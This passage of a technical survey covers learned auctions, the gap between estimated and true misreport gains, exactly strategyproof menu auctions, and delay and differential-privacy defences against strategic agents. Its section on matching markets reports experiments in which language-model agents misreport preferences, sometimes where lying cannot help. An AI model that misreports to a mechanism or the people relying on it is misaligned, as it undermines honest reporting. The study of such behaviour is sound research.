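The payments are also designed for a planner that wants to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs, whereas a seller may want revenue. If one bidder values a painting at 100 and another at 10, the rule sells it for only 10. The planner can move away from the plain sum to a limited extent. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) describes auctions that give each bidder a weight and add a bonus to particular allocations. They choose the allocation with the highest adjusted total and base the payments on that total, which keeps them strategyproof. Software can tune the weights and bonuses to increase revenue.

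In 1981, Roger Myerson found the auction that earns the most revenue from a single item. Even with two bidders and two items, the best strategyproof auction is still unknown outside special cases, so researchers have tried to learn one.

### Training a network against its own liars

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) presents RegretNet, a pair of neural networks that both take the bids as input. One outputs the probability that each bidder wins each item. The other outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the value it reported for its expected winnings. An honest bidder therefore never expects to pay more than its winnings are worth.

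Nothing in this design makes honesty the best choice, so training has to. Let $w$ be the networks' settings, $v_i$ bidder $i$'s true values, $v_{-i}$ the other bidders' values, and $u_i$ the bidder's utility. The misreport gain is

$$g_i(w)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{v_i'}\,u_i\big(v_i;(v_i',v_{-i})\big)-u_i\big(v_i;(v_i,v_{-i})\big)\Big],$$

the most that the bidder could gain by reporting some false $v_i'$, averaged over the values that bidders might have. (Dütting and colleagues call it regret, but it has nothing to do with a planner's regret over many rounds.) An auction is strategyproof if the misreport gain is zero for every bidder. Training adjusts $w$ to minimise a loss of the form

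$$-\text{revenue}(w)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,g_i(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i g_i(w)^2.$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ and $\rho$ set the training penalty for an auction in which bidders can gain by lying. The $\lambda_i$ rise during training as long as the gains from misreporting stay above zero. Their starting values also affect how the finished auction balances revenue against honesty, as *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) points out.

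The training program can't compute the maximum in $g_i$ directly, so it searches for false bids that benefit the bidder. It draws a sample of bidders, gives each one a false bid, and repeatedly changes that bid in the direction that raises the bidder's utility. Then it changes the networks so that the false bids it found help the bidders less, and searches again.

RegretNet came very close to nearly all the optimal auctions that economists had derived for several items. It also handled auctions with five bidders and ten items, far larger than theory could solve. With two bidders and three items, an older method based on linear programming took 69 hours, while RegretNet took just over nine and left bidders less to gain by misreporting.

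### Why a low estimate is not a proof

Each lie the search finds gives a lower bound on the misreport gain. If the search finds no profitable lie, one may still exist. Trying every report is infeasible in larger auctions because, with 1,000 possible bids on each of ten items, a single bidder has $10^{30}$ possible reports.

Dütting and colleagues prove that a low misreport gain on a large enough training sample carries over to new bidders. But the proof assumes the best lie for each sampled bidder is known, so it doesn't cover errors in the search for that lie. The misreport gain is also an average, so a few types of bidder can gain a lot from lying even when it is small.

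*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) searched harder for ways to profit by lying to several published auction networks. The search tried 1,000 false bids for each item in turn, keeping the bidder's other bids honest, and then started the usual gradient search from the best lies it found. The table shows the results for three bidders and ten items, with each bidder valuing each item between 0 and 1.

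| Network | Misreport gain from its original search | Misreport gain from the stronger search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer, the network from *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, appeared to earn far more than its rivals while leaving bidders almost nothing to gain by lying. But the original search for profitable lies tried only one starting lie per bidder. RegretNet's search used 1,000 starting lies with 2,000 steps for each, and its estimate of the gain from lying held up. For ALGnet, lying about a single item gained a bidder 0.0022, more than the original search had found when lies could cover all ten items. The method from You and colleagues is also much faster than an intensive gradient search. With five bidders and ten items, it reached the same estimate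 for ALGnet in 1.2 hours instead of 217. It is still a search, so even RegretNet's figure is only a lower bound on what a bidder can gain by lying.

An auction can earn more than the best strategyproof auction only if lying pays, so its revenue can reveal a problem even when no one has found a profitable lie. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) computes a ceiling on what any strategyproof auction can earn. The method attaches a weight to every possible lie, and any set of weights that meets a certain balance condition gives a valid ceiling. In an auction of two items whose best strategyproof revenue is known to be 12.74, RegretNet's reported revenue was 12.81. It exceeded the known best revenue in six of the seven variants tested. Real bidders would lie in those auctions, so the seller might never collect the reported revenue.

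### Auctions that are exactly strategyproof

Researchers can also build the guarantee into the auction by offering each bidder a menu of bundles and prices that doesn't depend on that bidder's report. Suppose the other bids lead the auction to offer item A for 30, item B for 50, or both for 70. A bidder that values A at 40 and B at 45 would gain 10 from A, lose 5 on B and gain 15 from both, so the auction gives it both. A false report couldn't get it a better option. *BundleFlow* (2025) cites a 1979 proof by Peter Hammond that a menu auction is strategyproof exactly when each menu ignores the bidder's own bid and the bidder gets its favourite option.

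With several bidders, two may choose the same item. GemNet, which Tonghan Wang, Jiang and Parkes introduced in 2024, learns the menus and then adjusts the prices with an exact optimisation method until the choices never conflict. The loss of revenue can be small. When values were uniformly distributed and a bundle was worth the sum of its items' values, GemNet's revenue was within 1.8% of Jiang and colleagues' ceiling with two bidders and two items, and within 3.7% with three bidders and two items.

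The price adjustment has to cover a grid of every value bidders could report. When a bundle can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, each bidder reports a value for every bundle, and ten items make 1,023 bundles. "BundleFlow" learns menus for a single bidder in this setting, but the grid is too large for the guarantee to extend to several bidders. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists two related problems as unsolved. One is to give flexible networks hard guarantees without restricting what they can express. The other is to find a search that provably never underestimates the gain from misreporting.

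### When today's report sets tomorrow's rule

Even an exact guarantee covers only one use of the mechanism. Suppose only Hill Farm can do a certain job, which costs it €10,000 a year. The planner announces a price of €20,000, asks the farm for its cost, and buys if the reported cost is below the price. In a single year the farm has no reason to lie, because its report can't change the price.

Now suppose that the planner sets each later price 10% above the farm's previous report. The farm earns €10,000 in the first year whatever it reports, because the report doesn't affect that year's price. After that, it earns €1,000 a year if it is honest and €10,900 a year if it reports €19,000 every year. When Hill Farm had to act like a high-cost farm, it gave up some profit first, but this lie costs it nothing.

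An and Du describe a 2019 study, *Adversarial Learning in Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, in which bidders in repeated auctions learned to exploit a seller that adapted its auction to past bids. The bidders didn't need to know exactly how the seller adapted it. An and Du compare this to data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, and list learning that provably withstands such attacks as another open problem.

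The same problem affects networks like RegretNet. Dütting and colleagues assume that the auctioneer knows how bidders' values are distributed. A real seller would probably estimate this from past bids, so a large bidder that expected to return would have a reason to bid low while the seller was collecting data. As with holdouts, the seller could set each bidder's terms using only other bidders' reports. It could also limit the effect of any one report by adding random noise, as differential privacy does.

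### Users who mislead their own software

Many people bid through software that learns on their behalf. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who enter private figures into a no-regret learning agent, which then plays many rounds for them. A user may do better by entering false figures, even though the agent then optimises for the wrong thing.

One of their examples has two firms that choose how much to produce. If they produce $q_1$ and $q_2$, the market price is $1-q_1-q_2$. Each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make, and each firm tells its agent a cost $x_i$. The agents then settle on the equilibrium for the declared costs:

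$$q_1=\frac{1+x_2-2x_1}{3},\qquad q_2=\frac{1+x_1-2x_2}{3}.$$

If firm 2 is honest, firm 1's true profit works out at $x_1(1.5-2x_1)/9$. This is largest at $x_1=3/8$, below the true cost of 1/2.

| Costs declared by firms 1 and 2 | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 0.028 and 0.028 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 0.031 and 0.016 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 0.020 and 0.020 |

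When firm 1 understates its cost, its agent produces more than is profitable for the firm at the current price. But the other agent learns to produce less, which more than makes up for the loss. Lying to its own agent makes firm 1 a Stackelberg leader, because its quantity of 1/4 is what it would choose if it could commit first and let firm 2 respond. Firm 2 has the same incentive to lie, and when each firm tells the lie that maximizes its own profit, both earn less than if both had been honest.

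The problem extends to mechanisms that are strategyproof for people who bid directly, such as the second-price auction, where a direct bidder does best to bid its true value. Kolumbus and Nisan report, citing a companion paper, that users of learning agents in these auctions gain by giving the agents false values. In first-price auctions, where direct bidders bid below their true values, users do best to tell their agents the truth. In a second-price auction, many different bids often earn an agent the same amount, so the agent may never settle on its user's true value. That probably gives users room to influence where the bidding ends up.

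A planner that relies on a strategyproof auction therefore needs to know whether its participants bid for themselves.

### Language models in matching markets

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested agents built on large language models in matching markets, which assign people to places such as schools without money. Five agents each ranked five places, and the mechanism gave each place to one agent. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which made strategic lying as easy as possible. The researchers used GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared five mechanisms under five sets of preferences, describing the market as one for jobs, high schools or nurseries, and ran each combination 100 times. The prompts explained how the mechanism worked but didn't name it or say whether honesty was the best strategy.

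Lying helps a participant most clearly in the Boston mechanism, which Boston once used to assign pupils to schools. Suppose Ana prefers school X to Y and Y to Z, and each school has one place. Ben lists X first and has priority over Ana there, while Cleo lists Y first. If Ana honestly lists X first, she loses it to Ben, and by then Cleo's place at Y is final, so Ana ends up at Z. If Ana lists Y first, she gets it because she has priority over Cleo there.

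Deferred acceptance removes the reason to lie by keeping every place provisional until the end. Ana can apply to X first, and when X rejects her and she applies to Y, Y gives her Cleo's place.

In the experiments, agents lied far more often under the Boston mechanism than under any other, and many of the liars got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. Under deferred acceptance, agents were nearly always honest (see table). The human figures come from earlier experiments.

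| Mechanism | Can an agent gain by lying? | Honest language-model agents | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Sometimes | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |

In random serial dictatorship, agents choose in a random order. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance runs ordinary deferred acceptance, removes an agent's claim to a place if that claim kept someone else out without getting the agent in, and then runs the procedure again. The first two rows compare agents and people on the same preferences. The human figures for random serial dictatorship come from studies with different instructions, so that comparison is looser.

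Under the efficiency-adjusted version, many agents who lied got a worse place than they would have had if everyone had been honest, even when the preferences allowed one of them to gain by lying. Hoshino and colleagues couldn't tell whether these agents had misunderstood the rules or tried to be too clever. Comparing each result with the one where everyone is honest also can't separate the effect of an agent's own lie from the effects of other agents' lies. Some liars may have got better or worse places because someone else lied.

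Agents also lied under top trading cycles, a strategyproof mechanism in which applicants in effect swap their priorities at different schools. Honesty rates for Gemini's agents were mostly between 70 and 90%, although no lie could have helped them. Across all the mechanisms, agents told the truth in 58% of cases when the market was described as a job market and 62% when it was described as one of two school markets. These were small markets with two models from 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for newer models or larger markets.

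Some agents named the mechanism or its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts had mentioned neither. Their honesty therefore probably comes partly from descriptions of famous mechanisms in their training data. They may be less honest in a newly learned auction, even an exactly strategyproof one, because nobody has written about how to bid in it.

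## Slowing and blurring what the planner learns

Agents may mislead a planner now to get better terms later, whether it learns from their reports or their behaviour. The most general defence is to reduce how much an agent's actions today affect its later treatment. The planner can respond late, so that the reward for misleading it comes too late for the agent to care much. It can also blur its data, so that no single agent changes the rule much.

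### A seller and one patient buyer

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller that deals with the same buyer in each of $T$ rounds, as when a website sells advertising space to a returning advertiser. In the simplest case, the buyer has a fixed value for the good, which the seller doesn't know. Each round the seller names a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The seller's regret is the revenue it would have earned by charging exactly the buyer's value every round, minus the revenue it actually earned.

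If the buyer doesn't discount the future, the seller can't beat a fixed price, as Albert and colleagues noted, so no pricing algorithm can keep this regret low. Suppose the value is equally likely to lie anywhere between €0 and €100, and the buyer knows the seller's algorithm. Each way of responding to the algorithm gives the buyer the good in some share $q$ of the rounds, at an average cost of $m$ euros a round. The algorithm therefore amounts to a menu of pairs $(q,m)$, and a patient buyer with value $v$ picks the pair with the highest

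$$vq-m.$$

The seller could offer the same menu in a single sale, with $q$ as the chance of getting the good, and earn the same amount on average. Myerson's work on optimal auctions implies that the best single sale to this buyer is a fixed price of €50, which half of all possible buyers accept. That earns €25 on average, while a seller that knew the value would earn €50 on average. Averaged over the possible values, the learning seller therefore loses at least €25 a round, so for some values its average loss per round is at least that large, however long the game lasts.

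Discounting gives the seller a chance because it can outlast the buyer. A buyer with discount factor $\gamma$ cares about the future roughly as much as if it lasted for

$$T_\gamma=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

rounds, its effective horizon. This is 10 rounds for $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. Haghtalab and colleagues put the lowest regret that any seller can guarantee in this problem at the order of $\log\log T+T_\gamma$. The second term is the price of the buyer's patience, and it doesn't grow with the length of the game.

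### Responding D rounds late

To get close to that limit, Haghtalab and colleagues make a forward-looking agent behave almost like a myopic one. Their planner chooses its action in round $t$ using only what happened up to round $t-D$.

Suppose every payoff lies between 0 and 1, and the agent considers an action that earns it less today than its best response would. Nothing the agent does now can change the planner's next $D-1$ actions, so the agent can't benefit until $D$ rounds have passed. At most, misleading the planner raises each later payoff from 0 to 1. Discounted to today, that is worth

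$$\gamma^D+\gamma^{D+1}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}=\varepsilon.$$

A rational agent therefore never gives up more than $\varepsilon$ in a single round. The table shows how long the planner must wait to bring $\varepsilon$ down to 0.01, which is 1% of the largest payoff an agent can get in a round.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Effective horizon $T_\gamma$ | Delay $D$ needed for $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
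|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 8 rounds |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 66 rounds |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 917 rounds |
| 0.999 | 1,000 rounds | 11,508 rounds |

A short delay may achieve nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$, the delay must reach 22 rounds before the bound drops below 1, the most an agent could give up in a round.

Even a long delay leaves small distortions profitable. Suppose the river planner sets Hill Farm's rate permanently from its cut in one trial year, but waits 66 years to apply it (an unrealistic delay, but the arithmetic is the same for shorter rounds). If the farm cuts 9.9 tonnes instead of ten in the trial year, it loses €1. The planner then sets a rate of about €2,020 a tonne instead of €2,000, which will earn the farm about €200 more a year. With $\gamma=0.9$, that extra income is worth nearly €2 today. The farm therefore still distorts its cut, but only by about 1%. When the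 planner responded the next year, the farm halved its cut, which doubled its rate.

### Learning from answers that are slightly wrong

The planner now needs a learning algorithm that tolerates errors of size $\varepsilon$. In the pricing problem, a buyer may refuse a price only slightly below its value, because it loses almost nothing by refusing. The planner can therefore tell from the answer whether the value is above or below the price only to within $\varepsilon$.

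Haghtalab and colleagues adapt binary search to this. The seller keeps a range that must contain the buyer's value and asks for the price in the middle. An ordinary binary search would then discard half of the range, but their seller keeps a safety margin of a quarter of the range's width, so it discards only a quarter. The seller then waits, charging a price that is below the buyer's value even by a cautious estimate. It ignores the buyer's behaviour during the wait, so the buyer has no reason to refuse. Here are the first five steps for a buyer whose value is €62 and whose $\gamma$ is 0.9, in a market where values run from €0 to €100.

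| Price asked | Answer | Range afterwards | Price while waiting | Rounds of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | Buys | €25–100 | €0 | 37 |
| €62.50 | Refuses | €25–81 | €0 | 40 |
| €53 | Buys | €39–81 | €6 | 43 |
| €60 | Buys | €50–81 | €25 | 46 |
| €65 | Refuses | €50–73 | €39 | 49 |

The buyer could have lied at the fourth step by refusing to buy at €60, because buying gains it only €2 and the delay rules out only lies that cost more than about €11. The range would then have become €39–71, which still contains the buyer's true value of €62. A lie can slow the search but can't push the true value out of the range.

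After 220 rounds, the seller knows the buyer's value to within €24. With a myopic buyer, five rounds of halving would have been enough to know it to within about €3. The seller loses less by waiting as the rounds go on, though, because the safe price rises towards the buyer's value while the waiting periods lengthen only slowly. The total loss from waiting levels off however many rounds remain, and the seller's regret is of order $\log T+T_\gamma\log T_\gamma$.

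The same recipe works for other games if the planner can find an algorithm that tolerates the errors. For security games with $n$ targets, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the defender's best strategy, if it wastes no guards, is also the one that leaves the attacker worst off. Each attack therefore gives the defender a lower bound on how much to guard the target. If the attacker strikes a target that is guarded 30% of the time, the best strategy must guard it at least 30% of the time, because guarding it less would leave the attacker better off than it is now. An attacker that gives up only $\varepsilon$ can shift this bound only slightly, so the defender subtracts a small margin.

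With one guard and ten targets, the defender can spread its unassigned coverage evenly over the targets. Each attack then determines where a tenth of that coverage goes, so less than 1% is still unassigned after 44 attacks. Earlier methods needed a number of attacks that grew with $n^3$ for $n$ targets, and they relied on the attacker best-responding exactly.

The next table gives the order of regret in four problems, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. In strategic classification, $d$ is the number of features.

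| Problem | Against a myopic agent | Against an agent with horizon $T_\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing, fixed value | $\log T$ | $\log T+T_\gamma$ |
| Pricing, new random value each round | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T+T_\gamma$ |
| Security game with $n$ targets | $n\log T$ | $n(\log T+T_\gamma)$ |
| Strategic classification | $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$ | $T_\gamma^{1/4}\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$ |

In pricing and security games, an agent's patience adds to the planner's regret a fixed amount that becomes negligible if the game is long enough. In strategic classification, patience multiplies the regret, and an agent with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$ roughly triples it. Haghtalab and colleagues also have a method for general Stackelberg games, but its regret can rise very steeply with the number of actions the planner can take.

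### Making use of the wait

The crudest way to build in a delay is to run $D$ copies of a learning algorithm, with each copy handling every $D$-th round. This works for any algorithm, but it can multiply the regret by $D$ because each copy has to learn from scratch.

Batching is usually better. The planner fixes its actions for a batch of rounds, then uses all the responses to plan the next batch. Within a batch it can still act usefully, for example by charging the safe price. When the buyer's value changes at random from round to round, the seller can instead try many prices in one batch and drop the poor ones later. This is why the buyer's patience adds to the regret in that problem rather than multiplying it.

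With batching alone, an action in the last round of a batch still affects the planner's very next move. Haghtalab and colleagues prevent this by running two copies of the learning algorithm on alternate batches, so that each copy's data goes unused for at least a full batch. This at most doubles the regret.

Haghtalab and colleagues describe all these arrangements as information screens, as if a third party stood between the agent and the planner and decided when the planner may see what the agent did. The more the screen hides, the less an agent gains by lying and the more slowly the planner learns. They leave open whether random delays, or screens that add noise, would do better than a fixed wait.

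In pricing and security games, the planner can avoid having to know how patient the agent is. Instead of picking a single $D$, it runs about $\log T$ copies of the search, with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. The slow copies receive nearly honest answers, so their ranges contain the truth, but the agent may have misled the fast ones. The planner starts from the slowest copy's range and narrows it with the ranges of faster copies for as long as they all overlap. In security games and fixed-value pricing, this multiplies the planner's loss from the agent's patience by about $\log T$. Nobody has shown whether this extra factor is avoidable.

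### Hidden preferences and hidden beliefs

Researchers have since combined the delay with learning problems in which the planner knows much less. In *Learning to Lead*, Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025) study a planner that doesn't know the agent's preferences or see its actions, and observes only the planner's own payoff and the agent's reports. In the river example, Hill Farm's costs would change with the weather every year. The farm would report that year's costs, the planner would apply the terms it had announced for that report, and the farm would then choose what to do.

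The algorithm first uses a delay to make the agent nearly myopic. It then works out the agent's preferences with tests that resemble binary search, varying the terms and watching which type the agent reports. Since each type has its own preferences, a matching step fits the test results together. Finally, the planner looks for the best terms, with a safety margin for errors in its estimates. The planner's regret grows like $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors.

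Wu and colleagues assume that the agent discounts the future, though the planner needn't know by how much. They also assume that the agent's type is drawn independently each round. That fits a farm whose costs vary with the weather, but not one that wants to hide costs that stay low for decades.

*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) applies the delay to a planner that steers an agent with information instead of money. In its example, a company sells access to a language model and charges by the amount of text. The company can estimate whether the model will handle a request, and it earns more whenever the customer goes ahead.

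Suppose going ahead is worth 1 to the customer if the request succeeds and costs it 1 if the request fails, and the customer believes that 40% of its requests will succeed. The company always recommends going ahead when it expects success, and also does so in a share $q$ of the cases where it expects failure. The customer gains by following the recommendation as long as

$$0.4-0.6\,q\ge 0,$$

so the company can set $q$ as high as two thirds. But it doesn't know the customer's belief, and a customer that ignored some recommendations early on could persuade it to settle for a lower $q$.

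Here the share $q$ acts as the price and the customer's belief as the customer's value. Li and Lin use this parallel to extend the pricing impossibility to this setting. They turn any learning algorithm into a menu for a one-off sale and show that the algorithm's worst-case regret is at least a sixteenth of the agent's effective horizon. If the agent doesn't discount at all, the regret grows in proportion to $T$.

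For agents that discount future rewards, one method combines binary search with a delay of $m$ rounds. The planner records how the agent reacts the first time a test signal comes up, then keeps the same policy for $m$ more rounds and ignores the agent's reactions during them. The agent can gain at most $\gamma^{m+1}/(1-\gamma)$ by misleading the planner. If the planner also counted the later reactions, the agent could wait until the end of the delay and influence the next policy almost at once.

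Once the planner has a good estimate, it backs off slightly from the policy that looks best, because a $q$ just above the customer's true limit would make the customer stop following the advice altogether. A tiny error could therefore lose the company a lot. Total regret is of order $\log^2T/(1-\gamma)$.

Li and Lin assume a planner that doesn't discount, an agent that does, and algorithm settings that depend on $\gamma$. Once the planner knows the agent's belief, it can benefit from the agent's patience. A patient agent will accept some bad advice now in return for good advice later, because the planner can threaten to stop informing it. In one of their 20-round examples with $\gamma=0.7$, this raised the planner's average payoff from 0.70 to 0.73.

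The 2026 framework of Vasileiou and colleagues assumes that agents best-respond to the current payments, so its guarantees don't cover forward-looking agents, such as a farm that adjusts its behaviour to influence next year's payment.

Adding a delay looks feasible, because the planner needs its trial payments less and less often, but someone would still have to prove that its estimates stay accurate despite small deliberate errors. With several agents, another problem is that delaying the planner's response doesn't delay the neighbours' responses. Marsh Farm could still change its behaviour next year because of what Hill Farm did this year.

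### Blurring each agent's data

Instead of acting late on what one agent does, a planner can make sure that one agent's data hardly affects its decisions. The standard tool is differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A randomised rule is differentially private at level $\kappa$ if changing one agent's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\kappa}$. (The literature usually writes $\varepsilon$ for this level.)

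Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar (2007) turned this into an incentive tool in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*. Let an agent's payoff from the planner's decision lie between 0 and 1, and let $U$ be its expected payoff when it is honest. A lie changes the probability of each decision by at most the factor $e^\kappa$, so it can raise the expected payoff to at most $e^\kappa U$. The agent therefore gains at most

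$$(e^{\kappa}-1)\,U\;\le\;e^{\kappa}-1,$$

which is about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is small. At $\kappa=0.01$, no lie is worth more than about 1% of the largest possible payoff. The bound holds whatever the other agents do.

Suppose the river planner has to choose between two payment schedules and wants the one that suits more farms. If it simply counted, a single farm could decide a close vote. McSherry and Talwar's method picks each schedule with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ farms favour the two schedules, the planner picks A with probability

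$$\frac{e^{\kappa s_A/2}}{e^{\kappa s_A/2}+e^{\kappa s_B/2}}.$$

One farm that switches sides changes each score by 1, which changes this probability by a factor of at most $e^\kappa$. The trouble is that the planner will sometimes pick the wrong schedule. Suppose 55% of farms favour A, and $\kappa=0.01$:

| Number of farms | Chance that the planner picks A |
|---|---|
| 100 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
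| 10,000 | 99% |

The randomness has to be large enough to hide one farm, so it is small relative to the difference the planner is trying to detect only when the group is large. With a hundred farms, the planner would do about as well by choosing at random, and with only Hill Farm and Marsh Farm the method is useless.

When the planner only sets one common rate from an average, having many agents greatly limits each one's influence, even without added noise. If 10,000 farms have marginal costs between €2,000 and €4,000, a single farm can move the average by at most 20 cents. Noise is most useful when a small change in the data can switch the decision, as in a choice between two schedules.

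A differentially private rule also gives agents almost no reason to be honest, because no single report changes the outcome much. A farmer who finds the form tedious may write down any figure. The problem is smaller for a planner that learns from actions. Hill Farm still earns the most this year by cutting ten tonnes at €2,000, and it will do so because it has nothing to gain from distorting its choice.

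Differential privacy can also make up for patience. Suppose that all the planner's later decisions, taken together, are private at level $\kappa$ with respect to what one agent does today. The agent's future payoffs are worth at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so misleading the planner gains it at most

$$(e^\kappa-1)\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a level of $\kappa=0.0001$ keeps this below 0.01 without any delay. In the example of the two schedules, the planner would then need a million farms instead of 10,000 to choose equally well. It would need even more if it used the same data for many decisions, because each decision reveals something about the data and the levels add up. Haghtalab and colleagues cite several auction designs that use differential privacy to limit what bidders gain by misleading the seller.

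### What the two defences cost

A planner that waits acts on old information. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the quantity the planner wants to learn drifts by 0.002 a round on a scale from 0 to 1 (an invented figure). After $D$ rounds the estimate is out of date by $0.002D$, and agents' lies can add an error of about $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$. The sum is smallest at a delay of about 60 rounds, where it is 0.14, nearly all from drift. If the quantity drifts ten times as fast, no delay brings the sum below 0.9, and the planner learns almost nothing. A slow planner keeps the lead that a fast one can lose to its agents, but that helps little if its rule no longer fits the conditions.

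Delay works least well against agents that discount the future only for the time value of money. A farm that discounts by 5% a year has a yearly $\gamma$ of 0.95, and the planner would have to wait 149 years to bring $\varepsilon$ down to 0.01. If the planner updates the rate every week, the delay needed rises to about 225 years, because the farm gives up only one week's income for decades of better terms.

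The delay needed is more reasonable when $\gamma$ reflects the chance that an agent will still be around. If a tenth of an app's users leave each day, a delay of 66 days is enough to deter them. But by then only about one in a thousand of the users who supplied the data remain, so the planner can use what it learned only for the people who replaced them, not to set personal terms based on each user's own behaviour. Haghtalab and colleagues' argument allows for this, since it requires every agent to discount the future but doesn't require any agent to stay.

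Differential privacy restricts personal terms more directly, by preventing Hill Farm's rate from depending closely on the farm's own record. The planner can still set different rates for hill farms and marsh farms, using a soil map, which no farm can change, and the records of other farms of the same kind. But these group rates would overpay some farms and fail to persuade others, and the loss grows as farms within a group differ more.

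The protection is weaker still against groups. If $k$ agents change their data together, the bound on what each can gain becomes $e^{k\kappa}-1$. At $\kappa=0.01$, each of ten farms acting together could gain up to 10.5% of the largest payoff. For 150 agents, the number of drivers who logged off together at Reagan National Airport, the bound is 3.5 times the largest payoff, so it guarantees nothing. To limit each member's gain to 1% in a group that size, the planner would have to divide $\kappa$ by 150 and would then need 1.5 million farms to choose between the two schedules as reliably as before.

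A group may also be more patient than its members. A farmer about to retire has a low $\gamma$, but a farmers' association that expects to negotiate with the planner for decades can compensate him for a bad year now and collect the higher rates after he retires.

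## Training and testing planners against agents that fight back

Delay and differential privacy come with proofs that bound how much an agent can gain by any strategy. Most learned planners have no such proof, so researchers test them against simulated agents. The results depend on how those agents behave and what the simulation lets them do.

A planner that relies on agents playing exact best responses can fail badly when an agent makes even a small mistake. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the planner moves first. Each cell lists the planner's payoff, then the agent's.

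| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Planner plays Top | 100, 100 | 50, 99 |
| Planner plays Bottom | 99, 100 | 99, 99 |

The agent always does best with Left, so a planner that trusts it to choose Left plays Top and expects 100. But Right gives the agent only 1 less, and an agent that is careless, or whose payoffs differ slightly from the planner's estimate, may well choose it. The planner then gets 50. If the planner plays Bottom, it gets 99 whichever the agent chooses.

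### Training against the worst plausible response

Zhao and colleagues train a planner to prefer choices like Bottom. If $x_0$ is the planner's policy, $x$ the agents' joint behaviour and $u_0$ the planner's payoff, their objective is

$$\max_{x_0}\;\min_{x\in X_\varepsilon(x_0)} u_0(x_0,x).$$

The set $X_\varepsilon(x_0)$ contains every joint behaviour in which no agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to a single fixed action. With several agents, the set often contains many joint behaviours even when $\varepsilon=0$. Ordinary training shows the planner only the one that the learners happen to reach, which may be unusually good.

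Finding the worst pattern is NP-hard in general. Zhao and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find a pattern within a fixed factor of the worst in "smooth" games, where there is a limit to how much worse selfish play can be for the group than the best outcome. For drivers choosing between roads whose delays grow in proportion to traffic, the algorithm finds a pattern at least 40% as damaging as the worst one.

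That algorithm is too slow for large simulations, so in their experiments they used ordinary reinforcement learning and changed what the agents wanted. During training, agent $i$ maximises

$$\frac{\lambda_i u_i-u_0}{1+\lambda_i},$$

where $u_i$ is its own payoff. With a large $\lambda_i$ the agent looks after itself, and with $\lambda_i$ near zero it only tries to hurt the planner. The training program keeps adjusting $\lambda_i$ to control how much of its own payoff the agent sacrifices. In a small test game, agents with a fixed $\lambda_i$ never reached some of the damaging behaviours that agents with an adjustable one found.

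Zhao and colleagues also argue that the set covers agents that look ahead, provided that $\varepsilon$ is at least the largest payoff divided by $1-\gamma$. This guarantee is weak because, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon$ has to be at least 1, which is the most any agent can sacrifice in a round. The set then contains everything the agents could do, and the planner can secure only its maximin payoff. A delayed response would help, because with a single agent and a delay of $D$ rounds, an $\varepsilon$ of $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$ should be enough.

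### Results in matrix games and a tax economy

In the first experiment, a planner and three agents each controlled one coordinate of a position on a four-dimensional grid with seven places along each dimension. The position determined everyone's payoff in each of 500 steps. Zhao and colleagues trained planners against various agents, then tested them on agents with other goals. A hostile agent subtracts $Q$ times the planner's payoff from its own. A risk-averse agent values each extra unit of reward less than the one before. The table gives the planner's average reward.

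| Planner trained against | Familiar agents | Hostile, $Q=0.25$ | Hostile, $Q=1$ | Slightly risk-averse | More risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 104 | −6 | −232 | 383 | 352 |
| Hostile agents, $Q=1$ | 131 | −23 | −47 | 286 | 290 |
| Worst plausible responses, $\varepsilon=50$ | 221 | 48 | −53 | 460 | 481 |

Even slightly hostile agents wiped out the ordinary planner's reward. A planner trained against very hostile agents did better than the ordinary planner against them, but worse against risk-averse agents. A planner trained against the worst plausible responses scored at or near the top in every column. The figures are noisy, though (the 221 has an error of 81), and they come from the best 10 of 20 runs because some runs failed to settle.

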